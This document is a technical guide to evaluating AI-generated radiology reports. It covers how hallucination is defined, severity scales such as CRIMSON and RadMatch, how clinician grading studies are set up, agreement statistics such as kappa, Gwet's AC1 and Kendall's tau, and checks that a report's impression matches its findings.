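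Many papers describe unsupported findings as hallucinations, but they define the word differently. Baharoon and colleagues use it for any abnormality in the candidate report that is absent from the reference report. *Hallucinations in medical devices*, by Granstedt, Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2025), limits it to plausible errors, which may be harmful or harmless. Plausibility depends on the user. A radiologist would quickly spot the error in a report that a male patient's uterus had been removed, so under this definition it might not be a hallucination for that reader.

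*On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) finds that published definitions of hallucination are inconsistent and sometimes contradictory. It recommends a narrow definition for images: AI-generated abnormalities or artefacts that look realistic but are false when compared with a reference scan.

*Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) uses the term "automated report-label discordance" for mismatches between labels that a program extracted from two reports. The original report could have omitted a visible finding, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the image was misread. The term is clumsy but describes exactly what the program measured.

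Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, use another definition. They count information that a single frontal chest X-ray cannot provide, such as the patient's history, a lateral view, a comparison with an earlier image or an unsupported measurement. By this definition, a reported pneumothorax that isn't there is an ordinary false positive, because a frontal X-ray can show one.

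The study covered 478 patients who came to a Seoul hospital's emergency department with fever or respiratory symptoms and had a chest X-ray and a CT on the same day. Five models wrote reports from the X-rays alone. Three chest radiologists rated these reports and the original radiologists' reports while viewing the X-rays, without knowing who or what had written each report.

They also used RADPEER, an American College of Radiology scale that rates how excusable a disagreement is separately from whether it matters clinically. The table shows how often they gave the worst rating, for an unacceptable and clinically significant miss. The last column gives the number of reports that described a lung opacity among the 221 patients whose CT showed none.

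| Source of the reports | Hallucination | Worst RADPEER rating | False lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.1% | 13.9% | 33 of 221 (15%) |
| AIRead | 0.3% | 5.3% | 65 of 221 (29%) |
| MedGemma | 5.4% | 16.8% | 116 of 221 (52%) |
| Lingshu | 11.0% | 43.0% | 24 of 221 (11%) |
| MedVersa | 12.3% | 25.9% | 29 of 221 (13%) |
| MAIRA-2 | 17.4% | 24.5% | 38 of 221 (17%) |

The hallucination rate is a poor measure of how often a model reports disease that isn't there. AIRead's rate was close to the radiologists', but AIRead reported false lung opacities about twice as often as they did. MedGemma had the second-lowest hallucination rate of the five models but reported by far the most false opacities. Its reports had a median length of 275 words, compared with five for the radiologists' reports, and tended to list many possible abnormalities.

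The hallucination rate is also a poor measure of how dangerous a model's reports are. MAIRA-2 hallucinated most often, but Lingshu received the worst RADPEER rating far more often than MAIRA-2 did because it missed so many findings, including all nine cases of pneumothorax.

The raters did not always keep to the definition. They recorded one hallucination in the radiologists' reports, which Lim and colleagues explain was a false-positive finding that one rater had interpreted as a hallucination. One misclassified rating out of 1,425 hardly affects the comparison with MAIRA-2, which had 248 hallucinations, but it matters more for the comparison with AIRead, which had four.

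The comparison with radiologists calls for caution because it comes from one hospital, where a doctors' strike increased the radiologists' workload during part of the study, and because at least one author is affiliated with Soombit.ai, the company that makes AIRead. These concerns do not affect the problem with the definition. An evaluator who publishes a hallucination rate should say whether it includes false positives or, preferably, report separate figures for unsupported findings and for statements that could not be inferred from the model's input.

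### Severity scales

Unsupported findings are common but often harmless. In the RadMatch study, a language model rewrote chest and abdominal CT reports and planted errors, all meant to be clinically significant. Radiologists who compared the results with the originals logged 1,582 errors, of which 57% were unsupported findings, 14% were errors of certainty and 9% were omissions. These proportions partly reflect which errors the researchers chose to plant. The radiologists judged 71% of the unsupported findings clinically insignificant, often because the added finding was benign.

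The simplest scale has two levels: an error is significant if it would change the patient's treatment or follow-up, and insignificant otherwise. Graders can learn this rule quickly, but they often disagree about which errors are significant. The scale also puts a missed pneumothorax that could kill within the hour in the same class as a missed nodule that needs another scan in a few months.

CRIMSON gives each abnormal finding one of four weights, based on criteria that its developers worked out with chest radiologists.

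| Level in CRIMSON | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1.0 | Tension pneumothorax |
| Actionable but not urgent | 0.5 | Nodule, moderate pleural effusion, consolidation |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | Extra rib in the neck, correctly placed tube |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Age-related wear of the spine |

RadMatch also has four levels, called tiers. Its developers adapted them from American College of Radiology guidance, which ranks findings by how soon someone has to act.

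| Tier in RadMatch | Action needed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Within minutes | Aortic dissection, bowel perforation |
| Urgent | Within hours or days | Abscess, pneumonia with consolidation |
| Notable | Follow-up, further tests or treatment | 7 mm gallbladder polyp, enlarged spleen |
| Routine | None | Simple cyst, fatty liver |

CRIMSON weights findings by level, so an urgent finding affects the score twice as much as an actionable one, whereas RadMatch uses its tiers mainly as a filter. RadMatch's main score is the number of errors in the top three tiers, so a missed dissection and a missed polyp each add one. When matched findings are in different tiers, the error takes the higher tier. Denying an urgent oedema is therefore an urgent error, even though "no pulmonary oedema" on its own would be routine.

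Other scales use the same words for different things. In Lu and colleagues' scale, "critical" means that a report contradicts itself so badly that readers would no longer trust it. Guan, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *A Clinically-Informed Framework for Evaluating Vision-Language Models in Radiology Report Generation*, worked with physicians to rate 12 types of error as low, medium or high clinical risk. However, the type of error alone rarely determines how serious it is. For example, reporting the wrong side matters a great deal for a kidney tumour but very little for a simple kidney cyst.

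#### Age and indication

The same finding can have different weights in different patients. Baharoon and colleagues give the example of calcium in the wall of the aorta, which has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old because it is expected, but 0.5 in a 25-year-old because it is unusual enough to need investigation.

In RadMatch, the indication can also raise the tier of a normal finding. "No pneumothorax" is critical after an injury but routine in a screening examination. An unexpected dangerous finding, such as an aortic dissection, is critical whatever the doctor was looking for. Old or expected abnormalities rank lower, so a small pneumothorax in a patient who already has a chest tube is at most notable.

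A grader needs the patient's age and the indication to apply such rules. If these have been removed from the dataset, the grader has to guess, and two reasonable guesses can lead to different classifications of the same error.

#### Sizes and locations

Attribute errors need their own thresholds, and the schemes do not always agree on them. Suppose a lung nodule measures 7 mm in the reference and 9 mm in the candidate. CRIMSON deducts nothing, because it allows differences of up to 4 mm for nodules of 6 mm or more. RadMatch counts the error as major, because the two sizes fall on either side of 8 mm, where the recommendations in lung nodule guidelines change. CRIMSON's developers designed its rules for chest X-rays, on which small nodules are hard to measure, whereas RadMatch also covers CT. Evaluators need to check a scheme's thresholds before applying it to another type of examination.

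Similar disagreements arise over location. Lu and colleagues give "right hepatic lobe lesion" as an example of a harmless rewording of "hepatic lesion in segment 7". Under RadMatch's rules, leaving out the segment is a major error if the lesion needs further tests or surgery.

### How CRIMSON calculates a score

CRIMSON first works out the credit for each finding that appears in both reports. A correct finding earns its full weight. A significant attribute error adds a penalty of 0.5, which reduces the credit:

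credit = weight × weight / (weight + penalties)

The score is then the total credit minus the weight of any false findings, divided by the total weight of the findings in the reference:

score = (credit − false findings) / reference weight

Suppose the reference has a pneumothorax with a weight of 1.0 and a moderate pleural effusion with a weight of 0.5, for a total of 1.5.

| Candidate | Calculation | Score |
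|---|---|---|
| Reports both correctly | 1.5 / 1.5 | 1 |
| Misses only the effusion | 1.0 / 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Misses only the pneumothorax | 0.5 / 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Reports no abnormality | 0 / 1.5 | 0 |

The candidates in the second and third rows have one error each, but the one that misses the pneumothorax scores half as high as the other. GREEN, the grader described in the previous section, gives all significant errors equal weight. If it counted only these two findings, it would give both candidates 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5.

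A score of 0 corresponds to a normal template. Baharoon and colleagues chose this baseline because they assume a radiologist starts from such a template and adds the abnormal findings. Correcting a candidate with a negative score would probably take longer than editing the template. A normal candidate scores 1 if the reference is also normal.

Now take a candidate that misses both findings and adds a consolidation and a nodule that the reference doesn't have, each with a weight of 0.5. The credit is 0 and the false findings weigh 1.0, so the first calculation gives −1.0 / 1.5 = −0.67. CRIMSON replaces negative results using the amount by which false findings exceed the credit, here 1.0:

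−1.0 / (1 + 1.0) = −0.5

However many false findings a candidate adds, this formula never quite reaches −1.

#### Some odd results

If a candidate report includes both findings but puts the pneumothorax on the wrong side, its credit for the pneumothorax is 1.0 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.5) = 0.67, and its total score is (0.67 + 0.5) / 1.5 = 0.78. That is higher than the 0.67 for missing the effusion, although a doctor who acted on the report could put a chest drain into the healthy side. Baharoon and colleagues defend partial credit because the report still draws the radiologist's attention to the abnormality. That makes sense for a draft that a radiologist will check against the image, but much less sense for a report that goes straight to the treating doctor.

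The penalty for a false finding also depends on the rest of the report. Adding a false nodule to an otherwise perfect report of the pneumothorax and effusion lowers the score from 1 to 0.67. If the patient had only the effusion, the same nodule would lower the score from 1 to (0.5 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0, which is no better than the normal template's score.

### Plain counts or weighted scores

The main argument for weighting errors is that a benchmark should not count a missed pneumothorax and a missed effusion equally. A model that makes few errors can still be dangerous if those errors are serious, and a plain count will not show this. Counting only significant errors is better, but it still does not separate findings that need action now from those that can wait.

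The weights are judgements, and they can decide which model scores higher. Suppose a reference report has a pneumothorax, a moderate effusion and a nodule. One candidate misses the pneumothorax, and another misses the effusion and the nodule. The first is better by plain count, with one error instead of two. CRIMSON gives both a score of 0.5, because it gives the pneumothorax twice the weight of each of the other findings. If urgent findings such as pneumothorax had a weight of 2.0 instead of 1.0, the first candidate would score 0.33 and the second 0.67. Ranking urgent findings above the others is much easier to justify than a ratio of exactly two to one.

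A weighted score also doesn't show which kind of error the model made. With the original pair of findings, a score of 0.67 can mean either that the model missed the effusion or that it reported both findings correctly but added a false nodule. A developer would respond differently to each error, as would a hospital deciding how closely to supervise the model.

Plain counts are easier to check, since a radiologist can review and reject each error. But they also depend on choices, such as whether a missed diverticulitis is one error or several, and long reports offer more chances for error than short ones. Comparisons with clinicians are also inconclusive. Bologna and colleagues found that a plain count from GREEN's prompt followed radiologists' own error counts fairly well but their overall quality ratings poorly.

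The safest option is to publish the number of errors of each type at each severity level. An evaluator who also wants a single score can calculate it from those numbers, if they fix the weights before testing any model. They should then repeat the calculation with other reasonable weights and report any change in how the models rank.

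## Setting up clinician grading and measuring agreement

An evaluator who wants clinicians to grade reports has to choose the clinicians, decide what they see and record, and plan how to handle disagreements. These choices affect both the grades and how closely the clinicians agree.

*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the more detailed grading studies. The study tested MAIRA-X, a model that Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic built to write chest X-ray findings, including the position of lines (catheters) and tubes. Nine radiologists graded the model's report and the original report for 600 examinations, 362 of which were of patients with at least one line or tube.

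### Who reads, and how many

All nine readers worked at the hospital that planned to use the model first. Three of them graded each report: one of the most senior radiologists, one with less experience, and one resident (a doctor still training in radiology). The residents tended to call more errors clinically significant than the senior radiologists did.

Experience also affects agreement. Verdone, Cardall and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting*, asked four senior radiologists and four residents to compare residents' draft breast imaging reports with the final versions. The senior radiologists agreed with one another more than the residents did on all three questions, so experienced readers are the better choice for building an answer key. But Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for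 assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, point out that readers with varied experience represent the wider profession better than experts alone.

The readers in both studies were radiologists, but whether an error is significant depends on what the treating doctor would do. For findings whose treatment is disputed, it may be worth asking a doctor from the relevant specialty.

Measuring agreement requires at least two readers to grade the same reports. A third reader makes a majority vote possible and finds more errors. The three readers in Sharma and colleagues' study flagged 671 faulty sentences or omissions in total, but 553 of these (82%) were flagged by only one reader. A single reader would have flagged 269 on average, or 40% of the total. Some of the extra flags may have been mistaken, but a study with one reader per report would have given a very different error count.

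Readers can each grade a subset of the scans, but the same readers should grade all the candidate reports for a given scan. Otherwise, a model can score badly just because its reports went to a strict reader. Including some spare cases also helps. Sharma and colleagues had to exclude 39 of their 600 examinations because at least one grade was missing or invalid.

### Blinding and access to images

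Readers should not know which reports a model wrote. Hiding the names may not be enough, because style can reveal the source. In the Seoul study described in the previous section, one model's reports were far longer than the radiologists'. The evaluator can ask readers at the end to guess who wrote each report, and check whether they did better than chance.

Readers also need to grade independently of one another and of any automatic grader. In Verdone and colleagues' study, readers recorded their own answers before seeing GPT-4o's, then judged whether the model's feedback was helpful.

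Readers can judge whether a candidate report matches the reference report from the text alone, but to judge whether the candidate is true, they need the scan, and also the earlier scans if the report mentions change. Sharma and colleagues provided both. Evaluators should expect lower agreement when readers use images, because radiologists agree less about images than about text.

### Written rules and practice cases

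The rules should state which differences count as errors, what makes an error significant and how to count an error that appears twice. Sharma and colleagues defined a significant error as one that the treating doctor needs to know about and that could affect safety or care, such as a missed large pleural effusion. An insignificant error, such as a missed hiatal hernia after surgery, still needed correcting. They told readers to ignore style.

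Even expert readers can interpret a simple scale differently. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026), 17 specialist chest radiologists reviewed 1,000 chest X-rays to build a benchmark called REVEAL-CXR. They saw each X-ray with a list of findings that language models had extracted from the original report, but not the report itself. They rated each list "Agree all", "Agree mostly" or "Disagree". The instructions reserved "Agree mostly" for plausible lists, including those with subtle or doubtful findings. The radiologists did not consistently separate it from "Disagree", so Wei and colleagues had to merge the two ratings.

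A practice round would probably have revealed this problem. In a practice round, all the readers grade the same 20 or so reports, compare their answers and help rewrite any unclear rules. They then grade a new batch to check that agreement has improved, since they would remember the answers to the first. None of these reports should count towards the final results.

### Error lists, ratings and preferences

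Clinicians can list each error, rate the whole report or choose the better of two reports. Listing errors is slow, but other people can check the list, and the evaluator can later change how much each error counts without repeating the grading.

A rating is faster, but two readers can give the same rating for different reasons. Sharma and colleagues asked for both a list and a score from 1 (significant errors) to 3 (acceptable as it is). Two radiologists gave one report a 2, so their scores agreed, but one wanted to add a healed fracture of the upper arm and the other wanted to add that there was no free air under the diaphragm. A third radiologist gave the report a 3.

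Some readers also rate more strictly than others. In *MonteRET*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four residents to rate chest CT reports from 50 cases on a scale from 0 (strongly acceptable) to 4 (strongly unacceptable). One resident's ratings of the new system's reports averaged 1.17, while another's averaged 0.70. But all four rated the new system better than a simpler version that lacked some of its components, including the search for similar past reports. The ratings are good evidence of which system was better, but weaker evidence of whether either was good enough.

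Preferences are largely unaffected by how strict each reader is, because the reader compares the two reports directly. However, a reader can prefer one report even when both are dangerous, and the choice doesn't show how large the difference was. For most evaluations, it makes sense to have readers list errors and then add an overall rating or preference, which can capture problems such as poor organisation.

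### Settling disagreements

The evaluator can settle disagreements by majority vote, by discussion or by asking a senior clinician. A majority vote is simple but can discard a serious error that only one reader noticed. In Sharma and colleagues' study, one original report described a collapsed left lung. Two readers found nothing to change, but the third noticed a slight flattening of the heart's border, which raised the possibility of a tension pneumothorax. In this condition, trapped air presses on the heart and can kill quickly. The three most senior radiologists later confirmed that the omission was a critical error.

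Those three reviewed every case in which any reader had flagged a critical error. After their review, the share of reports with critical errors fell from 4.6% to 3.1% for the model and from 3.0% to 1.2% for the original radiologists. The panel couldn't catch critical errors that all the readers had missed, because it looked only at flagged cases. It was also not fully independent, since one of its members had already graded each report.

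When significant errors are rare, a flag from one reader should be enough to trigger a panel review. The evaluator should include some unflagged reports in that review so that the panel can find errors the readers missed. Agreement has to be calculated from the grades the readers gave before any discussion, so the evaluator needs to keep those grades.

### Percent agreement, kappa and rare errors

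Percent agreement is the share of reports that two readers grade the same. It is easy to understand, but some of the agreement may be due to chance. If both readers call nearly every report clean, they will agree most of the time even if they choose the faulty reports at random.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the readers would agree if each assigned grades at random but used each grade as often as they actually did. The table shows two fictional sets of 100 reports. In both sets, each reader calls five reports faulty that the other calls clean.

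| | Errors rare | Errors common |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers say clean | 88 | 45 |
| Both readers say faulty | 2 | 45 |
| Readers disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

When errors are rare, each reader calls 93 reports clean and seven faulty. Chance agreement is 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.87, so:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.23

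When errors are common enough that each reader calls half the reports faulty, chance agreement is 0.50. If observed agreement is 0.90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

Kappa can even be negative. If the readers had agreed on 90 clean reports and no faulty ones, agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be −0.05. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes a similar case. Statisticians call high agreement with low kappa the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that it tends to occur once one outcome makes up more than 60% of cases, and recommends Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa.

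AC1 has the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. With two grades, chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of reports that the readers call faulty. In the first set, p is 0.07, so chance agreement is 0.13 and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13) = 0.89.

The higher figure, AC1, isn't necessarily the better one. Between them, the two readers called 12 reports faulty, but they agreed on only two of those. That disagreement matters to a hospital that wants to know which reports are dangerous, and kappa reflects it better than AC1 does. The clearest solution is to publish the counts. The evaluator can also calculate agreement separately for each grade, by doubling the number of reports to which both readers gave that grade and dividing by the total number of times they used it. For faulty reports this gives (2 × 2) / (7 + 7) = 0.29, and for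 clean reports (2 × 88) / (93 + 93) = 0.95.

Many papers label kappa values, usually calling 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Geijer and colleagues warn against using these labels for AC1, and against comparing kappas between studies except in broad terms. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* gives an example from psychiatry in which the same diagnoses had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so the agreement would be "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1.

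### Other measures of agreement

| Measure | When it fits | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any set of categories | Includes agreement by luck |
| Cohen's kappa | Two readers, unordered categories | Falls when one category dominates |
| Weighted kappa | Two readers, ordered grades | Depends on the order and the weights |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more readers, one category dominates | Can be high when readers rarely agree on faulty reports |
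| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of readers, missing grades | Also falls when errors are rare |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores or error counts | Has several versions with different results |
| Kendall's W | Three or more readers who rank the same reports | Is well above 0 even for random rankings |
| Kendall's tau | Two readers' rankings or error counts | Ignores differences in overall strictness |

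Weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. With quadratic weights, a difference of two grades counts four times as much as a difference of one. The weighted version of AC1 is called AC2.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It suits studies in which different readers grade different reports, but it doesn't solve the problem of rare errors. For the first set in the table above, alpha is 0.24.

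The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between reports. Suppose one reader scores four reports 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The intraclass correlation for consistency is 1 because both readers put the same distances between the reports, but the one for absolute agreement is 0.77 because the second reader always scores a point lower. Evaluators also have to state whether the figure describes a single reader or the average of several. If single readers have a reliability of 0.50, the average of three has a reliability of 0.75. Geijer and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 30 varied cases and three readers.

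Kendall's W measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly several readers rank the same reports. With three readers, W is (1 + 2r) / 3, where r is the average rank correlation between pairs of readers. If the readers rank at random, r is about 0, so W is about 0.33.

Across all pairs of reports, Kendall's tau is the share that two readers put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.40 means they order 70% of pairs the same way. A version called tau-b adjusts for ties, which are common in error counts. If one reader always lists twice as many errors as the other, tau is still 1.

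### Agreement on CT reports: MetricEval-BodyCT

MetricEval-BodyCT, the set of CT reports with planted errors described in the previous section, shows how much agreement depends on the question asked. The *RadMatch* researchers released it in September 2026. They started with 100 CT reports from several US centres, half of the chest and half of the abdomen and pelvis. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote three versions of each report in the same style and planted up to seven errors in each version. Sixteen of the 300 versions had no planted errors.

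Two of four radiologists compared each version with the original report, without knowing which errors the model had planted. They recorded the type of each error, the line it was on and whether it would change the patient's management or follow-up. They also ranked the three versions of each report.

Across 600 readings, the radiologists logged 1,582 errors, or 2.6 per reading. They called 460 of them (29%) significant, although all the planted errors were meant to be significant. They rarely raised false alarms, logging only three errors in 32 readings of the versions without planted errors. The number of errors they logged rose with the number planted, but averaged only 70% to 84% of it.

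| What the two radiologists judged | Kendall's tau-b |
|---|---|
| Number of errors | 0.69 |
| Number of significant errors | 0.40 |
| Ranking by fidelity to the original | 0.65 |
| Ranking by how well the impression answers the clinical question | 0.67 |
| Number of unsupported findings | 0.82 |
| Number of measurement errors | 0.82 |
| Number of omissions | 0.66 |
| Number of certainty errors | 0.59 |
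| Number of errors in comparisons with earlier scans | 0.42 |

The radiologists agreed fairly well on how many errors a report had (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.74), but much less on how many were significant (0.31 to 0.49). The agreement figure for comparison errors is much less certain, because only eight of the 100 sets of reports differed in the number of these errors.

Different standards for what counts as a significant error probably explain much of the gap, but not necessarily all of it. The radiologists recorded only about 0.8 significant errors per reading, so one changed judgement could often reverse the ranking of two reports.

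The design probably raised the agreement on all errors. Some versions had no planted errors and others had seven, so they were easier to rank than reports from two similar models. The number of planted errors alone correlated with the radiologists' totals at a tau-b of 0.70. Report length can also raise agreement, since longer reports have more room for errors. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) found that report size partly explains how closely an automatic grader matches experts' error counts, and it could also partly explain agreement between two human readers. The RadMatch researchers reduced this problem by balancing length across the error levels.

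Agreement on significance is sometimes higher. For RadPref, a set of chest X-ray reports that Baharoon and colleagues used to test CRIMSON, the average tau-b between three radiologists was 0.89 for all errors and 0.77 for significant ones. The radiologists classed false and missing findings by urgency, which may have improved agreement. But X-ray reports are simpler than CT reports, and each pair of candidate reports came from two different language models, so the differences may have been easier to see.

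### Agreement on chest X-rays

In the lines-and-tubes study, Kendall's W for the scores from 1 to 3 was 0.44, which Sharma and colleagues describe as moderate. With three readers, this means an average rank correlation of only about 0.16. The readers found about four-fifths of the reports acceptable, which left few differences to rank, but they still clearly disagreed about which reports had faults.

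*TransXplainRRG* (Mondal, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that writes chest X-ray reports, along with language models that reorganise or shorten those reports. Two radiologists answered four questions about 100 cases.

| Question | Percent agreement | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| What risk does the original model's report pose? | 55% | 0.303 | 0.446 |
| What errors does the reorganised report have? | 92% | 0.468 | 0.713 |
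| What errors does the list of abnormal findings have? | 79% | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Is the list of abnormal findings safe? | 100% | Undefined | None given |

The question about errors in the lists had 79% agreement but a much lower kappa than the question about risk categories, which had 55%. Chance agreement, calculated from the kappa formula, was about 77% for list errors, because most lists had none, and about 35% for risk categories. The radiologists agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance on which lists had errors and what kind they were.

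On the last question, both radiologists gave every case the same label, so chance agreement is also 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. This result doesn't show whether they would agree about an unsafe list, because neither found one.

The weighted kappa values depend on a questionable ranking of errors. Mondal and colleagues scored a list 1 if it missed a finding, 2 if it included a false or wrongly classified one, and 3 if it had both missing and false findings. Missing a finding isn't obviously less serious than inventing one, so unweighted kappa is easier to defend here.

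For REVEAL-CXR, Wei and colleagues report a kappa of 0.622 for agreement on whether the suggested list of findings was fully correct. Kappa for individual findings was above 0.7 for nine of the 12 but only 0.484 for airspace opacity, a whiter area on the X-ray where something other than air seems to fill the lung. One difficult finding can lower an overall figure, which is a good reason to check agreement for each category, as *Measuring agreement among several raters* advises.

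These kappas are probably higher than the kappas between pairs of radiologists would be, because Wei and colleagues compared each radiologist with a majority vote that included the radiologist's own. When three readers split two to one, two of the three agree with the majority, but only one of the three possible pairs agrees.

### Why readers disagree, and what better rules can fix

Low agreement can come from missed errors, different thresholds for significance, style or real ambiguity. To find out which, the evaluator can show each reader the errors that they didn't log but another reader did, without naming that reader. If the reader accepts the error and its significance, they had missed it. If they accept the error but call it insignificant, their threshold differs. If they consider both versions acceptable, the difference is stylistic, and if they can't tell which version is right,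 the case is ambiguous.

Better grading rules do little to stop readers from missing errors. Two readers in Sharma and colleagues' study overlooked the signs of a possible tension pneumothorax, and no definition of a critical error would have made them notice. A checklist of organs or shorter grading sessions may help, but adding another reader is the most reliable remedy.

Rules can reduce differences in readers' thresholds. With a criterion such as "would change treatment or follow-up", readers have to imagine what the treating doctor would do. A rule based on a guideline can be more specific, for example by giving the size at which a lung nodule needs another scan. Readers also need the patient's age and the indication. Some differences will remain because doctors disagree about when to act.

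Differences in style are the easiest cause of disagreement to fix. In Verdone and colleagues' study, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.767 for whether the draft left out or added important findings, but 0.595 for whether it described them with the right terms. Some radiologists at their hospital gave the size and location of every breast cyst, while others wrote only that both breasts had benign cysts. Verdone and colleagues say that when GPT-4o and the readers disagreed about descriptions, it was mostly over whether such changes mattered or were only stylistic. A general instruction to ignore style may not be enough, since Sharma and colleagues gave one and a reader still added the healed arm fracture. The grading rules should list the differences that do not count, with examples.

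Disagreement is hardest to handle when the image is ambiguous. In one of Sharma and colleagues' cases, the model reported that the tip of a catheter was in the large vein just above the heart. One radiologist accepted this, another changed the location to a vein on the right side of the upper chest, and a third thought the tip had looped up into the neck. A grading rule can't settle where the tip is. Telling readers to accept the report whenever they are unsure could raise agreement, but it would also hide real errors. Another image might settle the location. Without one, the evaluator should mark the position as disputed and leave it out of the main score.

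## Checking whether the impression matches the findings

An impression can contradict the findings, leave out an important one or add a claim the findings do not support. Many doctors read only the impression, so they may not notice these mismatches. Flint (2025) warns emergency doctors about this in *Radiology Report Risk Avoidance Reminder* and advises them to read the whole report. Researchers are now testing whether language models can catch these mismatches.

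### Kinds of mismatch

A good impression always differs from the findings, because the radiologist selects which findings to include and interprets them. The table uses the diverticulitis CT from the first section to show which differences are acceptable and which are mismatches.

| Kind | Mismatch in the impression | Acceptable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Side | Mass in the right kidney | "Left renal mass" for "mass in the left kidney" |
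| Site | Mass in the left adrenal gland | Leaving out that the mass is in the upper pole |
| Severity | Severe wear of the spine, when the findings have "mild" | "Minor" for "mild" |
| Disease present or absent | Diverticulitis with an abscess, when the findings have "no abscess" | "Uncomplicated diverticulitis" |
| Omission | No mention of the kidney mass | No mention of the liver cyst |
| Unsupported addition | Liver metastases | "Suspicious for renal cell carcinoma" |
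| Certainty | "Possible kidney mass", when the findings describe it without doubt | "Probable renal cell carcinoma" |
| Priority | Kidney mass listed last, after the worn spine | Kidney mass listed before or after the diverticulitis |

The first four kinds are contradictions, which are the easiest to recognise because the two statements can't both be true. *ReEvalMed* (2025) gives a serious example, in which "lungs are clear" follows a description of a large pleural effusion, atelectasis and possible consolidation.

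Omissions are harder to judge. *RadCoT* counts a liver cyst that appears only in the findings as a discrepancy, although it is usually right to leave a simple cyst out of the impression. *CARE* (2026) calls a finding essential only if it drives the overall impression or changes the clinical interpretation. A practical test is whether a doctor who read only the impression would treat or follow up the patient differently from one who read the whole report. That doctor would miss a possible cancer if the impression left out the kidney mass, but leaving out the cyst would not affect the patient's care.

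*CARE* checks for additions by giving each sentence one of three labels. A sentence is supported if it adds no new clinical meaning to the findings, partly supported if it adds an unstated interpretation of a real finding, and unsupported if it contradicts the findings or introduces a new diagnosis, cause or recommendation. These rules suit a summary that should add nothing, but they are too strict for an impression. Radiologists are expected to give advice such as "Recommend referral to urology", which would count as unsupported.

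A radiologist may also use the images and the patient's history, which a model given only the findings does not have. If the patient once had melanoma, "possible melanoma metastasis" can be a sound conclusion even if melanoma is not mentioned in the findings.

In the example, the impression can express doubt about the cause of the kidney mass, but not about whether the mass exists. Small changes in wording rarely matter, and *ReEvalMed* treats "may be" and "appears to be" as equivalent.

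Radiologists can reasonably list the findings in an impression in different orders, so the order should count as a mismatch only when the priorities are clearly wrong, such as when a dangerous finding appears below a trivial one. None of the error-checking tests described below includes this kind of mismatch.

### Which section is right

If the findings place a mass in the left kidney and the impression places it in the right, at least one section is wrong. Left-sided pain in the indication, or a side repeated in several sentences, could hint at the correct side, but someone has to look at the images to be sure. A checker should therefore show the radiologist both statements instead of rewriting the impression to match the findings.

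Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, tested the effect of having a program correct the impression. They had seven models write findings and an impression from chest X-rays. A language model turned the findings into a list of statements marked true or false, and a logic program combined these with clinical rules. The program counted a diagnosis in the impression as supported if there was no case in which the findings and rules held but the diagnosis was false. It also listed diagnoses that followed from the findings but were missing from the impression.

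This check can reveal both unsupported diagnoses and omitted ones. On average, 99.4% of Qwen3-VL-8B's diagnoses followed from its own findings, but the model stated only 87.4% of the diagnoses those findings implied.

The researchers then deleted every unsupported diagnosis and compared the rest with the labels in two public collections. The remaining diagnoses were more often right, but the program had also deleted some correct ones, either because the findings were incomplete or because it had failed to extract the evidence. For MedGemma-27B on CheXpert, the share of stated diagnoses that were right rose by only 0.2 percentage points, while the share of actual diagnoses that the model stated fell by 6.0 points. The program also treats every unmentioned finding as absent, which is often wrong.

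### How often radiologists' own sections disagree

Radiologists' own reports give a human baseline for how often impressions omit lung nodules mentioned in the findings. At one academic hospital, a language-processing program searched all chest CT reports from October 2009 to September 2010. It found nodules in the findings of 3,401 reports but in the impressions of only 2,162, which is 36.4% fewer. Some of these omissions were reasonable, because many nodules need no follow-up.

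*Follow-up of incidental pulmonary nodules and the radiology report* (2014) covers only nodules that needed follow-up under published guidelines. The researchers reviewed 1,000 CT scans of the lung arteries that emergency doctors had ordered, and classified 96 nodules by where in the report the radiologist had mentioned them. Twelve (13%) appeared only in the findings, and none of the 12 received the recommended follow-up. Of the other 84 nodules, 28 (33%) received it. Twelve is a small number, but if each of those nodules had also had a 33% chance of follow-up, there would have been a less than 1% chance that none of them received it.

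The 13% figure is the better baseline for important omissions because the 36.4% figure includes nodules that radiologists were free to leave out. The two figures come from different hospitals, so the difference between them doesn't measure how many omissions were harmless.

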